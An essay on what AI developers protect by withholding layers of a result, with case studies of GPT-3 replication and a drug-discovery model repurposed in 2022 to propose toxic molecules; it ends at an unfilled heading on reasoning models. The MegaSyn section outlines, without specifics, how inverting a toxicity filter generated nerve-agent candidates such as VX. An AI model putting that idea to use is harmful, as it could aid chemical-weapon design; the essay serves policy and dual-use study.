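# What is protected when an AI developer withholds an idea, a description, code, weights or data

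## The layers of an AI result, and how to measure the delay from withholding one

A company or university group that builds a new AI system decides how much of the work to make public. It can publish the paper, the code, the data and the finished system. It can also publish the paper but keep the code private, or offer the system on a website and keep everything else private. Developers withhold parts of their work to stay ahead of competitors, to protect intellectual property or private data, and to prevent misuse.

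What a developer gains by withholding part of a result depends on how long outsiders need to rebuild that part, how much it costs them, and how many of them can do it at all. Withholding code probably protects less than it used to, because AI systems can now turn a published description into a program with little effort. But outsiders who lack the code often lack other things too, some of which are harder to get.

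### One classifier, seven layers

A layer is one part of an AI result that a developer can publish or withhold separately. Even a small image classifier has seven: idea, description, code, settings, data, weights and access. PyTorch, a free software library for building neural networks, offers such a classifier as a tutorial. It sorts colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks. Suppose nobody had built such a classifier before, and its developer could release the layers one at a time.

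The idea is the knowledge that something is possible, or a summary of the approach in a sentence or two. An example is that a neural network can learn to sort new photographs if it is shown enough labelled ones. An outsider who has only the idea knows that the effort can succeed and roughly where to direct it, but still has to do everything else.

The description is the written account of the method, usually a paper, sometimes with pseudocode (a program's steps in half-formal English). The tutorial's outline would be a very short description: load and normalise the images, define a convolutional network (one that passes small learned filters across the picture), define a loss function to score its errors, train the network, and test it. An outsider can use a fuller description to write new code without seeing the developer's, which is called reimplementation, but they have to guess wherever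 the description is vague.

The code is the program that carries out these steps. The settings, or hyperparameters, are values and small design choices that people fix before or during training, such as how strongly each error changes the network (the learning rate) and how many images it processes at a time (the batch size). Code without data has nothing to train the network on. A list of settings is useless on its own, but with a description it saves the outsider a long search by trial and error. Published code often contains the settings, but a developer can release one without the other.

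The data here are the labelled photographs. The tutorial uses a public collection called CIFAR-10, and a companion package to PyTorch includes a loader for it, so an outsider can easily get this layer. With only the data, they could train a classifier by some other method and perhaps get one as good. If the developer had taken and labelled the photographs privately, an outsider with both the paper and the code would still have to gather their own collection.

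The weights are the numbers a network learns in training. PyTorch's tutorial saves them to a single file after two passes over the training images. Anyone with that file and a few lines of code to rebuild the network's structure can classify photographs without training the network. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that once the weights are released, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies.

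Any laptop can run a classifier of this size, but someone who has the weights of a large language model may still lack the hardware to use them. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculate that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight high-end graphics processors even at reduced numerical precision. They estimate that the processors cost $200,000 or more, excluding servers.

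Access, the last layer, is use of the model through the developer's own service. An outsider sends in a photograph and gets a label back, and the developer can monitor, limit or end this use. Some information still gets out. The outsider could send in thousands of unlabelled photographs and train a second model on the answers, a technique called distillation. In a milder example from Solaiman (2023), *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, outsiders worked out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 language models by testing them through the company's online interface.

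Solaiman sorts the parts of a system into three groups by what outsiders can do with them. The first is access to the model itself, which covers the weights and the ability to query or adapt the model. The second is for risk analysis and consists of the training and fine-tuning data, information about the people who helped to adapt the model, and evaluation results. The third is for replication and consists of the technical paper, the training code, settings such as the batch size, and records from the training run. She warns that the groups overlap. The original training data are in the risk analysis group, but nobody can replicate the same model without them, even with everything in the replication group. If a developer published the classifier's paper, code and settings but withheld its training data, outsiders still couldn't reproduce that particular classifier.

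Layers describe only what a developer releases. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) treats timing and audience as separate choices, so a developer may give a layer to a few partners first or release it later. Staged release is a choice about timing, in which smaller or weaker versions of a model come out before the full one, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

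### What developers publish, and what researchers think they should

Frameworks such as PyTorch made the code layer much easier to replace. They supply ready-made network parts, loss functions and data loaders, and they automatically calculate how each weight should change after an error, which programmers once had to work out themselves. The code for the whole classifier fits on a page or two. Coding agents are language models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human help. They can now do much of the remaining work from a written description, though not for every paper.

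Neither tool supplies data that a developer has withheld, or settings that a paper leaves out. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) describes how each omission hinders an independent team. Without code or pseudocode, the algorithm is ambiguous. Without the data, or how they were split for training and testing, the team has to spend time and compute (processing power) finding data that give comparable results. Without details of the experiment, it has to search for the settings. The researchers also used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. Among the empirical papers, the share with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024, and the share using open datasets rose from 68% to 91%.

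Weights are released less often in the two specialist fields for which counts exist. *Towards an Understanding of Context Utilization in Code Intelligence* (2025) surveys 146 papers on software that helps programmers, of which 65 shared code, 57 shared data and 15 shared weights. Secrecy may not be the reason, since the earlier models were simple and other people had less need of their weights. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 39% of papers on large models for satellite imagery and similar data released no weights. In 19% of all the papers, the code was public but the weights were not, so anyone who wants to use one of those models has to try to train it again.

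Researchers' opinions about what their colleagues should share follow roughly the same order. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 people with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in September and October 2019. Each respondent rated three aspects of research, drawn at random from seven, on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A high-level description of the methods averaged 4.81, a detailed one 4.52, code 3.74, training data 3.54 and the trained model 3.46. While 84% thought researchers must always publish the high-level description, only 22% thought so of the trained model. Only 17% of those contacted took part, and the survey is seven years old, so the order of the items is more reliable than the exact figures. The order also fits the common practice of publishing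 a paper and keeping the rest. Whittlestone and Ovadya observed in 2019 that few researchers published the models, data and source code needed for a straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons.

### Who gains from a released layer

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing AI research helps people who want to do harm. On the attackers' side, they first consider counterfactual possession, which is whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, because they could discover it themselves or get it from one another. They then consider whether attackers could absorb and apply it. To do so, attackers have to notice the research, understand it, and have whatever money, equipment and know-how the publication does not supply.

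Publication makes the most difference to people who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. A well-staffed state laboratory may be able to discover everything in a paper on its own, and an amateur may be unable to use any of it. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range of ability between these two a "Goldilocks zone", and they place it differently for each layer. A strong scientific insight helps highly capable groups that had narrowly missed it. Code helps less capable groups, because the strongest ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford the training run.

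If a coding agent can help a person of modest skill turn a paper into a program, releasing the code helps that person less than it did in 2020, and withholding it keeps fewer people out. The point about weights still holds, because a coding agent doesn't cover the cost of the hardware.

Publication also helps defenders, and in computer security that is often reason enough to disclose a flaw, because the vendor writes a patch within weeks and sends it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that this carries over to AI. They give the example of a gang that used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, leaving aside the other benefits of openness.

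The sharpest disagreement is over a third route to the knowledge, publication by another research group. Whittlestone and Ovadya give this possibility as one reason for scepticism about restricted release, and reply that a delay may still matter if defenders use the time. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the possibility when they decide whether to publish. If each group publishes because another will, everybody publishes, so they want a researcher to ask which decision the whole field should take. That seems sound as advice before the event, but it doesn't help in judging a past case, where any release by a rival ended the protection whether or not anyone should have counted on it. Debate about open weights has since settled on a practical comparison of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 describes wide agreement on judging "marginal" risk, meaning how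 far a release raises or lowers a risk relative to closed models and other existing technology.

### A simple model of the delay

A rough formula shows how the layers combine. It is only an illustration: it comes from no study, and the numbers are invented.

*delay = time to work out the method + the longer of (writing code, assembling data) + tuning + training run*

The formula counts only the longer of the two middle tasks because a team can write the code and assemble the data at the same time. Tuning, the search for good settings, requires both the code and the data. If the developer has published a full description, the first term is close to zero, and the example leaves it out.

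Suppose that outsiders need 10 weeks to assemble the data, 6 to write the code, 4 to tune and 3 for the training run, and that a coding agent cuts the time for writing the code to 1 week.

| | Code takes 6 weeks | Code takes 1 week |
|---|---|---|
| Data take 10 weeks | 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 weeks | 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 weeks |
| Data are public | 6 + 4 + 3 = 13 weeks | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 weeks |

When the data is private, the agent doesn't shorten the delay, because the programmers finish early and wait for the data. When the data is public, the agent saves five weeks. In general, withholding the code adds only the time outsiders still need to write it after the work on the data is done. Withholding the data therefore matters more when the code is quick to write. If the code takes six weeks, keeping the data private delays outsiders by four extra weeks (17 against 13). If the code takes one week, it delays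 them by nine (17 against 8). If the developer publishes the weights, someone who only wants to use the model has to wait only for the download.

The example's assumptions are open to objections. A person working alone cannot do two tasks at once, so the total time is 23 weeks with slow coding and 18 with fast coding, a saving of five weeks even though the data are private. Agents may also speed up data collection and tuning, which the example doesn't include. Tuning consists largely of trial training runs, so a shortage of compute lengthens both of the last two terms for an outsider.

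Measuring the delay in weeks also leaves out money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A group that cannot raise that much cannot start the training run, however quickly somebody writes the code.

### Problems in measuring it

In real cases, the separate terms are rarely on record. Usually the only records are the dates of the first public sign of a result and the first independent replication or equivalent. The replication time is the gap between these dates. A replication is independent work that comes close to the original result on the same measure. An equivalent is a different system that performs as well as the original.

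Someone may have replicated a result before the first known replication and kept it secret. A company that rebuilds a competitor's method has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an attacker has stronger ones. The time to the first known replication is therefore an upper limit on the time the fastest outsider needed. A long gap may also mean that nobody tried very hard. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) allowed at most 40 hours to reproduce each study. Ten attempts failed among the studies for which they had data but no code, and they listed time among the causes for seven of those. Such a failure shows that 40 hours were too few, but it doesn't show whether 80 would have been enough.

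It is also hard to judge what counts as a close reproduction. Gundersen and colleagues separate experiments that give identical output from experiments whose output differs but supports the same conclusion. An equivalent can differ from the original even more. A rival might match the classifier's accuracy with another kind of network and other photographs, without rebuilding the withheld layer. This is as good as a copy for someone who just wants photographs sorted, but the date it appeared is poor evidence of how hard the original data or settings were to reconstruct.

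Replication time is hardest to interpret when a rival was already working towards the same result before the announcement. Suppose a developer announces a result in January and a rival shows an equivalent in May, which gives a replication time of four months. If the rival began the previous September, the work took eight months, and the announcement may not have helped at all. An outsider who started in January with only the published layers might have needed far longer than four months. The four months are still a fair measure of the developer's lead over this rival, which a full release in January would have given away, but they are a bad estimate of how long the withheld layers take to rebuild.

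## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022: what knowing the idea was worth

In May 2020 OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The model learned by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, as the company's earlier GPT-2 had, and was mainly just larger. The paper described the architecture, the training process and the settings. Within two months outsiders were using the model through an online service that OpenAI later charged for. The company withheld the weights, the training code and the training data.

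*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers caught up with GPT-3. Cottier uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of trained models, code, datasets and algorithmic insights from one group to another. It can happen when a developer publishes something, when outsiders replicate it, when they change an existing method slightly and get something comparable or better, or when two groups reach the same idea independently. He left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have played a part.

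He counts a model as a replication only if it has the same architecture as the original, is trained from scratch, and scores within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

### Seven months to a better model, 23 to a copy

Seven months after the GPT-3 paper, in December 2020, Google's London AI laboratory DeepMind finished training a better model called Gopher. Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, 23 months after the paper, in May 2022.

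The seven months run to the end of Gopher's training, but DeepMind didn't publish a paper on it until December 2021. The first publicly announced equivalent was HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, about a year after GPT-3. The seven months also leave out earlier work at DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, has said that colleagues there began to scale up language models soon after he joined in October 2019.

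With OPT-175B the error is in the other direction. Meta had a trained model 78 days after starting the project, including 33 days for the training run, and published about four months later, so some 16 months of the delay came before the project began. Cottier counts nine other models of GPT-3's kind that came before OPT-175B, and none of them appears to have been an explicit attempt at replication. Besides Meta, he knows of one group that set out to copy GPT-3, an independent research collective called EleutherAI. It couldn't get enough processors and ended up with GPT-NeoX-20B, a model about a ninth of the size.

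Meta's copy only just qualifies as a replication. Its accuracy was about 2% worse than GPT-3's on average over the 14 benchmarks for which both had results, and Cottier's threshold was 2%. He calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary and chose it partly because Meta's paper described the two models as comparable. With a 1% threshold, he would have found no replications.

### What DeepMind and Google lacked

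Before GPT-3 appeared, DeepMind and Google had the engineers, text and computing power to build a similar model. Cottier concludes that they didn't build one because they hadn't realised how useful such models are, or how predictably they improve with size.

The second point matters because a training run on this scale costs millions of dollars, and few organisations will spend that on a guess. In January 2020 OpenAI researchers had published "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which showed that a language model's prediction errors shrink along a smooth curve as its developer adds weights, data and compute. A developer could therefore train small models and extend the curve to forecast how well a much larger one would predict text. GPT-3 confirmed the forecast and showed that better prediction brought practical abilities.

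DeepMind then built Gopher and a successor, Chinchilla, and Google built PaLM. Cottier doubts that anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to either laboratory. If he is right, withholding the code, data and weights gained OpenAI almost nothing against its two strongest rivals, because they needed only the idea, which OpenAI had published in the paper.

The evidence for this is thinner than the evidence on costs, and consists mostly of the order of events and a few conversations. Irving said that GPT-3 gave DeepMind "an organizational push", which suggests it strengthened a plan the laboratory already had. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought Google clearly had the resources to build such a model first, but she couldn't say whether it would have made the work a priority. She found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not especially surprising. So other developers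 may have been held back more by reluctance to spend than by the lack of an insight, and a competitor's success can also overcome that reluctance.

OpenAI seems to have tried to keep the idea quiet. It published the paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results, and for about six weeks Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% or 2% of the peak they reached in late July, after people with access to the model had posted demonstrations on Twitter. The most popular demonstration showed the model writing working software. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the biggest accelerator of similar projects, ahead of donated compute and free software for large training runs. He is unsure whether the publicity persuaded DeepMind and Google, or whether the paper or inside knowledge had already done so. A company that sells access to a model can't hide what the model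 does, so it can protect the idea only until it has customers.

### How long OpenAI could have kept the idea

Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the scaling laws paper, another developer would have developed a comparable model or discovered the scaling laws in about six months. He is 90% confident that the true figure is between 1 and 18 months.

He began by asking how far ahead of expectations GPT-3 was. He had three estimates:

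- The average trend in the compute used to train language and other AI models would have reached GPT-3's level about 25 months after it was published.
- The upper edge of the trend for language models, which he judged by eye from a graph, would have reached it after 2 months.
- A researcher at an AI safety laboratory thought that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in this direction about 12 months early.

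He gave these weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

*0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months*

He then lowered the result from 11 months to 6, partly because Turc had not been surprised and partly because the large laboratories had become more interested in language models since 2018. Equal weights would have given 13 months before any adjustment. The six-month estimate is therefore an informed guess based partly on arithmetic.

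They also fit poorly with what happened. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's work by six months too. Gopher was ready seven months after the GPT-3 paper, so by that estimate it would have taken about 13 months without the paper. To match GPT-3 within six months without the paper, another laboratory would have had to work faster than DeepMind did with it. Somebody might have found the scaling laws that quickly, and Cottier's estimate allows for this. A finished model seems more likely to have taken closer to a year, which is still well inside his interval.

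OpenAI and DeepMind kept their results to themselves for a while by holding back finished work. Cottier estimates that the GPT-3 paper came out four months later than it could have, and the Gopher paper nine months later. His best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, seven months before publication. Gopher's paper came out 12 months after its training ended. In each case, he allows about three months for evaluating the model and writing the paper. Both delays seem to have been partly intended to put off wide access to a powerful model.

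Going by these dates, OpenAI finished its training run 14 months before DeepMind finished its own, and half of that time had passed before the paper appeared. Cottier believes that both delays slowed other developers significantly, though he doesn't say by how much. But an OpenAI employee remarked that a delay of a few months doesn't really count.

### What everyone else lacked

Knowing the idea was not enough for developers with less money than Google, who mainly lacked compute and secondarily lacked skilled people. Cottier puts the final training run at $12 million for GPT-3 (90% interval $5 million to $33 million) and $1.7 million for OPT-175B ($1.5 million to $2.3 million). Including failed runs and preliminary experiments roughly quadruples the compute cost, to $49 million for GPT-3 ($15 million to $130 million) and $6 million for OPT-175B ($4 million to $10 million).

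Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's, largely because it came later. Meta had a newer generation of Nvidia processors, up to six times more efficient than those used to train GPT-3, and could draw on two more years of published methods and free software. Withholding the weights forced outsiders to pay for their own training run, but the price of a run fell quickly.

Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier estimates that with about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3, because the team had to get nearly everything right the first time. He estimates that with about $10 million, a developer could make mistakes and still succeed, and would need only about four people with two years' combined experience of training large models. He is 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3's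 publication, every publicly known model like it was built by or with a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million. Groups without that money relied on sponsors. EleutherAI trained its smaller model on free compute from CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its hardware.

The code, the data and the settings were minor compared with these sums. The table gives Cottier's estimates for each layer, with 90% intervals in brackets.

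| Layer | OpenAI's choice | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Published | Saved 8% of the compute needed for a replication (1% to 20%) |
| Code | Withheld | Delayed EleutherAI by 2 months (1 to 6 months) and Meta by 2 weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| Data | Withheld | Delayed EleutherAI by 4 weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |
| Weights | Withheld | Left Meta to spend $6 million on compute ($4 million to $10 million) |

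EleutherAI lost about four times as much time as Meta to the missing code, which fits Shevlane and Dafoe's view that code mainly helps less capable groups. The two weeks Meta lost were a small part of the 23 months. The gap would have been wider if Nvidia had not published Megatron-LM, a program for training very large language models, which both groups used. Nvidia sells the processors needed for such training, so it had a commercial reason to give away software much like the code OpenAI kept private.

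Data was little obstacle to outsiders because GPT-3 was trained mostly on public web text, which they could collect again. Cottier estimates that assembling the raw data would have cost $660,000 ($270,000 to $1.3 million), about a thirtieth of what a typical project of this kind spent on compute.

The developers of all nine models published their settings, which could otherwise have been a larger obstacle. EleutherAI adopted GPT-3's values because it couldn't afford to search for its own with a model of that size. Cottier says in his summary that this saved the group a month, but elsewhere he says two weeks. He suspects that laboratories publish such details to make their results credible and to attract researchers, who like others to be able to check and build on their work.

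### How far to trust the estimates

These figures come from one researcher's work of about 500 hours, which included interviews or correspondence with some 30 experts. Cottier warns that many of his estimates span a factor of ten, that his cases all come from one narrow field, and that several conclusions rest more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence. He also describes the study's database as a work in progress in which most cells would stay empty.

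His ranking of the obstacles is more reliable than his estimates in months. Even at the low end of his interval, compute cost seven times as much as the raw data, so data could not have been the main expense unless he was badly wrong. Code and compute are harder to compare, because one is measured in weeks and the other in dollars. The figures for code also depend on his guess about what EleutherAI and Meta would have done with a program they never saw.

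A bigger problem is that only two groups set out to copy GPT-3, and one succeeded. If ten well-funded teams had started in June 2020, the first copy might have arrived before Gopher, at a higher price than Meta paid. Some of GPT-3's creators, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic, could also have rebuilt a similar model in private. The 23 months therefore reflect the demand for a faithful copy at least as much as the difficulty of making one.

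### Publication since 2022

In 2022 Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading language-model developers, which he took to be Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would publish less from then on, and they have. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* described plans at both companies to share less of their research. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to stop competitors from benefiting. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

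Six months is also Cottier's central estimate for how long the idea behind GPT-3 would have stayed undiscovered. An embargo probably gains a developer less time now, because more laboratories are working on the same problems and a rival is more likely to find the result before the embargo ends. But every large developer already knows that scaling up a language model is worthwhile, so an embargo now protects particular methods instead, and a rival may not guess those from using the product.

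OpenAI published a full description of GPT-3, but some companies now withhold the description as well. According to Stanford University (2025), Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and Google released its report for Gemini 2.5 significantly late. Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in the university's 2023 ranking of AI companies by transparency. In 2025, they ranked last and second-to-last among the six companies scored every year.

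People in the industry disagree about whether this secrecy slows progress. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff at leading laboratories said it has little effect, because researchers change employers so quickly that the work might as well be public. Hassabis, who was running DeepMind at the time, thought the retreat from open research was slowing the field. He called the retreat a shame but understandable under commercial pressure.

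Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki that support the staff's premise. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's founder also notes that departures increased as the publication rules tightened. If the rules were one of the causes, the embargo has been driving out some of the people who know what it protects. Still, a researcher who changes jobs takes an idea to one new employer, usually a rich one, while a paper gives it to everybody. This kind of secrecy probably holds back universities and small companies more than the rivals it is aimed at.

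## A drug-discovery model turned to toxic molecules, 2022: the idea published, the details withheld

In March 2022 a small drug company published an idea that might help someone design a chemical weapon. A specialist could act on it for almost nothing, whereas acting on the idea behind GPT-3 cost a developer millions of dollars.

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals uses AI to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. Its program MegaSyn proposes new molecules and normally discards those likely to be poisonous. The organisers of Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on how new science might contribute to chemical and biological weapons, asked the company to speak about how others could misuse its technology. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, then used MegaSyn to generate toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. According to Scientific American's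 *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the program proposed 40,000 substances in under six hours. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules, many of which the program predicted to be more toxic than VX.

Ekins and Urbina didn't narrow down the list, or make or test anything. After the conference, they wrote a short article with Filippa Lentzos, who studies security at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory, part of the Swiss defence department. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it as "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery". Dual use means that the same technology can be used for both peaceful and harmful ends.

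### What the team published and what it kept back

The article gave the idea, an outline of the results and part of the description. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins recalls that the team left out many details from the start, and that the journal and its reviewers then asked the team to remove more. He found it hard to say enough without being vague. The company had never licensed MegaSyn to anyone, so outsiders had no access to the program and did not have its code or weights.

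The team also withheld the list of molecules, which isn't one of the seven layers because it is an output of the system. Developers rarely need to protect outputs separately, but here the output was potentially the most dangerous item. Urbina told Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that he would encrypt the file heavily, and he kept it on a computer with no internet connection. Other scientists and strangers emailed to ask for the molecules, and Ekins turned them all down.

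Most of the team's starting materials were already public, including the data and much of the software. Urbina estimated in an interview with *The Verge*, quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *AI suggested 40,000 new possible chemical weapons in just six hours*, that someone who could program and knew some machine learning could build a similar system in "a good weekend of work". One of the article's critics, von Csefalvay (2022), estimated in *A different shade of grey* that people who already have models for designing drugs would need a few hours and about $100 of rented computing.

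Neither figure comes from a test. Anyone who repeated the work to do harm would have kept it secret, so the case doesn't show how long replication takes. But even if Urbina's estimate is ten times too low, withholding the code and weights delayed a specialist by only a few weeks.

### Data, idea and attention hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several forms the information can take, and three apply here.

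A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The data hazard here is the list of molecules, which the team withheld completely. The list is a much weaker hazard than such a blueprint. Ekins called the work "incredibly preliminary" because the team hadn't looked into whether anyone could make the other molecules the program had invented. The team also hadn't checked the toxicity predictions by experiment.

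An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to build a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. He adds that just showing something is possible can make others more likely to try it and succeed. The team published an idea of this kind along with a demonstration. Ekins told Radiolab that he wouldn't release the list as well because it was bad enough to "put the article out there and tell people how to do it". The program's rediscovery of VX showed that it could identify a real chemical weapon, but not that any of the new molecules would work as one.

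An attention hazard comes from pointing out an especially potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already public. An adversary has to search through many ways to do harm to find the effective ones, and anyone who singles one out shortens that search. Bostrom notes that people who discuss defence can do this by accident, because they concentrate on the greatest vulnerabilities. A public warning about misuse therefore always carries some attention hazard.

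The team had less control over the attention the paper received than over anything else. The journal released the article early by mistake, before the authors could arrange a press embargo, and made it free to read for a month to compensate. *Wired*, the *Washington Post* and *The Economist* covered it. Ekins thought the paper would have received less notice at another time, but it appeared during a war waged by a country known for using chemical weapons. As with GPT-3, publicity probably spread the idea much further than the paper alone would have.

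Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the hidden information is valuable. He cites *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. The team did not handle the list clumsily, but it did announce that a list of potential chemical weapons existed and that nobody could see it.

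### Whom the missing details keep out

Von Csefalvay argues that the idea was never a secret, because just about anyone who has designed drugs by computer knows that a program built to reduce toxicity can also increase it. If he is right, specialists learned nothing from the article, and only the attention hazard remains.

But Ekins and Urbina were specialists, and according to Radiolab the thought had never occurred to them before the invitation. Once the organisers asked the question, the two researchers needed very little time to answer it. Both accounts could be true, because specialists may have had all the knowledge they needed without thinking of using it this way. In that case, the article's main danger was that it might prompt a specialist to try, and the missing details offered little protection because a specialist could fill them in.

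Withholding the details hinders people who can't program or train a model, but most of them couldn't make a nerve agent either, so it prevents little harm. Von Csefalvay makes a similar point about software restrictions, citing a remark attributed to the Scythian prince Anacharsis that laws are like cobwebs, which catch the weak but fail to hold the powerful.

Withholding the list makes more sense, because it could help skilled chemists who can't build such a model. Ekins refused to share it for roughly this reason. He expected chemists to look for the molecules that were easiest to make, and then make them. Still, a chemist with bad intentions could find a programmer, who would need only about a weekend if Urbina was right. Since 2022, coding agents have probably made withholding the list even less useful, because they can supply some of the programming skill.

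### Whether the warning was worth the risk

Ekins and Urbina considered deleting the file and telling nobody. They decided against it because other people could do the same, or might have done it already, and nobody could prepare for a misuse they had never heard of. Urbina said the team thought about publishing because of how low the barrier was to doing this. Lentzos hoped the work would be a useful starting point for policy.

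The low barrier is also a reason to stay silent. If the work is easy, more people need the warning, but more of its readers could do the work themselves. Urbina told Radiolab, "We could inspire instead of prevent." The team decided to say enough to show that the danger was serious, but to leave out the specifics.

Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that the team's ethical intuition was "exactly right". He was referring to the team's decision to stop once it had demonstrated a potential threat, so his comment supports the limits of the experiment more clearly than its publication. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that software able to produce so many hazardous candidates so quickly could speed up weapons production.

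Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, found the article "a little bit too alarmist". She said past programmes have repeatedly shown that what is possible in theory may not be possible in practice, and that scientists who tried to make existing agents slightly more harmful very often failed. She compared the list to the ingredients for a cake, which are far from a finished one. In *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, an Asimov Press essay, Chris Bassil argues that AI hasn't produced miracle drugs on its own partly because many difficult steps follow the design of a molecule, and that turning a predicted poison into a weapon requires the same steps. Bassil limits this argument to the near term, and it will weaken if AI gets better at the later steps.

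Radiolab's presenters replied to the cake comparison that excellent chefs do exist. A government with experienced weapons chemists might manage what an amateur could not. Von Csefalvay argues that such a government has little reason to want a new nerve agent, because the known ones are lethal enough and toxicity is only one of many properties a weapon needs. Radiolab also suggested that the new substances would be untraceable and incurable. In his essay, written five months before the programme, von Csefalvay says that a new structure might not escape detection and that he expects existing antidotes to work just as well against new nerve agents.

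The sceptics have the stronger case on the weapon itself, since nobody on the other side showed that the list would shorten any of the difficult steps. But it doesn't follow that publishing was a mistake. If the threat is small, the article gave attackers little help, and it also had little value as a warning.

Von Csefalvay objected to the publicity mainly because he feared that headlines about murderous software would lead to regulation that hindered honest researchers without making anyone safer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thought regulation could be premature until someone had shown that the technology would readily help to develop weapons. Among the people quoted here, those who had published the idea worried most about inspiring an attacker.

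### Policy proposals and later warnings

In March 2022 Ekins, Urbina and some of their colleagues briefed officials from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council by video. The officials asked whether the list of molecules was locked away, and then whether they could have it. Ekins refused, saying only that handing it over didn't feel right, and the officials accepted his decision. The list might have helped the government to prepare, but the government was also among the organisations best able to make the molecules.

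The article proposed that developers put users on a waiting list and check their credentials before giving them models, data or code that they could easily misuse. It also proposed offering drug-design systems only through an online interface, which Ekins suggested could limit how many molecules a user generates at once. The team suggested a hotline for reporting misuse and better ethical training for science and computing students. They said the company would restrict any models it offered to outsiders.

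Most of these controls restrict access, so they work only if outsiders can't easily build an equivalent system. In 2022 a specialist could build one from public data and software, which nobody could withdraw. Access controls would be more effective for a future system that depended on data expensive or difficult to collect. A developer could also leave hazardous data out of a model, as some developers of open biological models have done.

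The four authors returned to the subject in July 2022 with a letter in the same journal, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022). In August, Ekins and Lentzos discussed why governments should address the regulation of machine-learning software more quickly in a podcast, *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use* (Patja, Sewell and colleagues, 2022).

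By March 2023, Ekins, Lentzos and colleagues were worried about AI systems that design proteins. In *There's a 'ChatGPT' for biology. What could go wrong?* (2023), they reported that the papers on two recent models, ProtGPT2 and ProGen, contained no evidence that the developers had considered misuse. They added that protein designers put their software in public repositories, seemingly without thinking about security. They asked developers to "stop, look, and listen" by considering how others might misuse a new system, looking at what other scientists have done about the problem, and listening to warnings. The developers may have thought about misuse without writing it down. But if Ekins and colleagues were right, a year of publicity had brought the idea to a very large audience and done little to change practice in a neighbouring field.

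## Reasoning models, 2024 and 2025: the method hidden, then published without its settings

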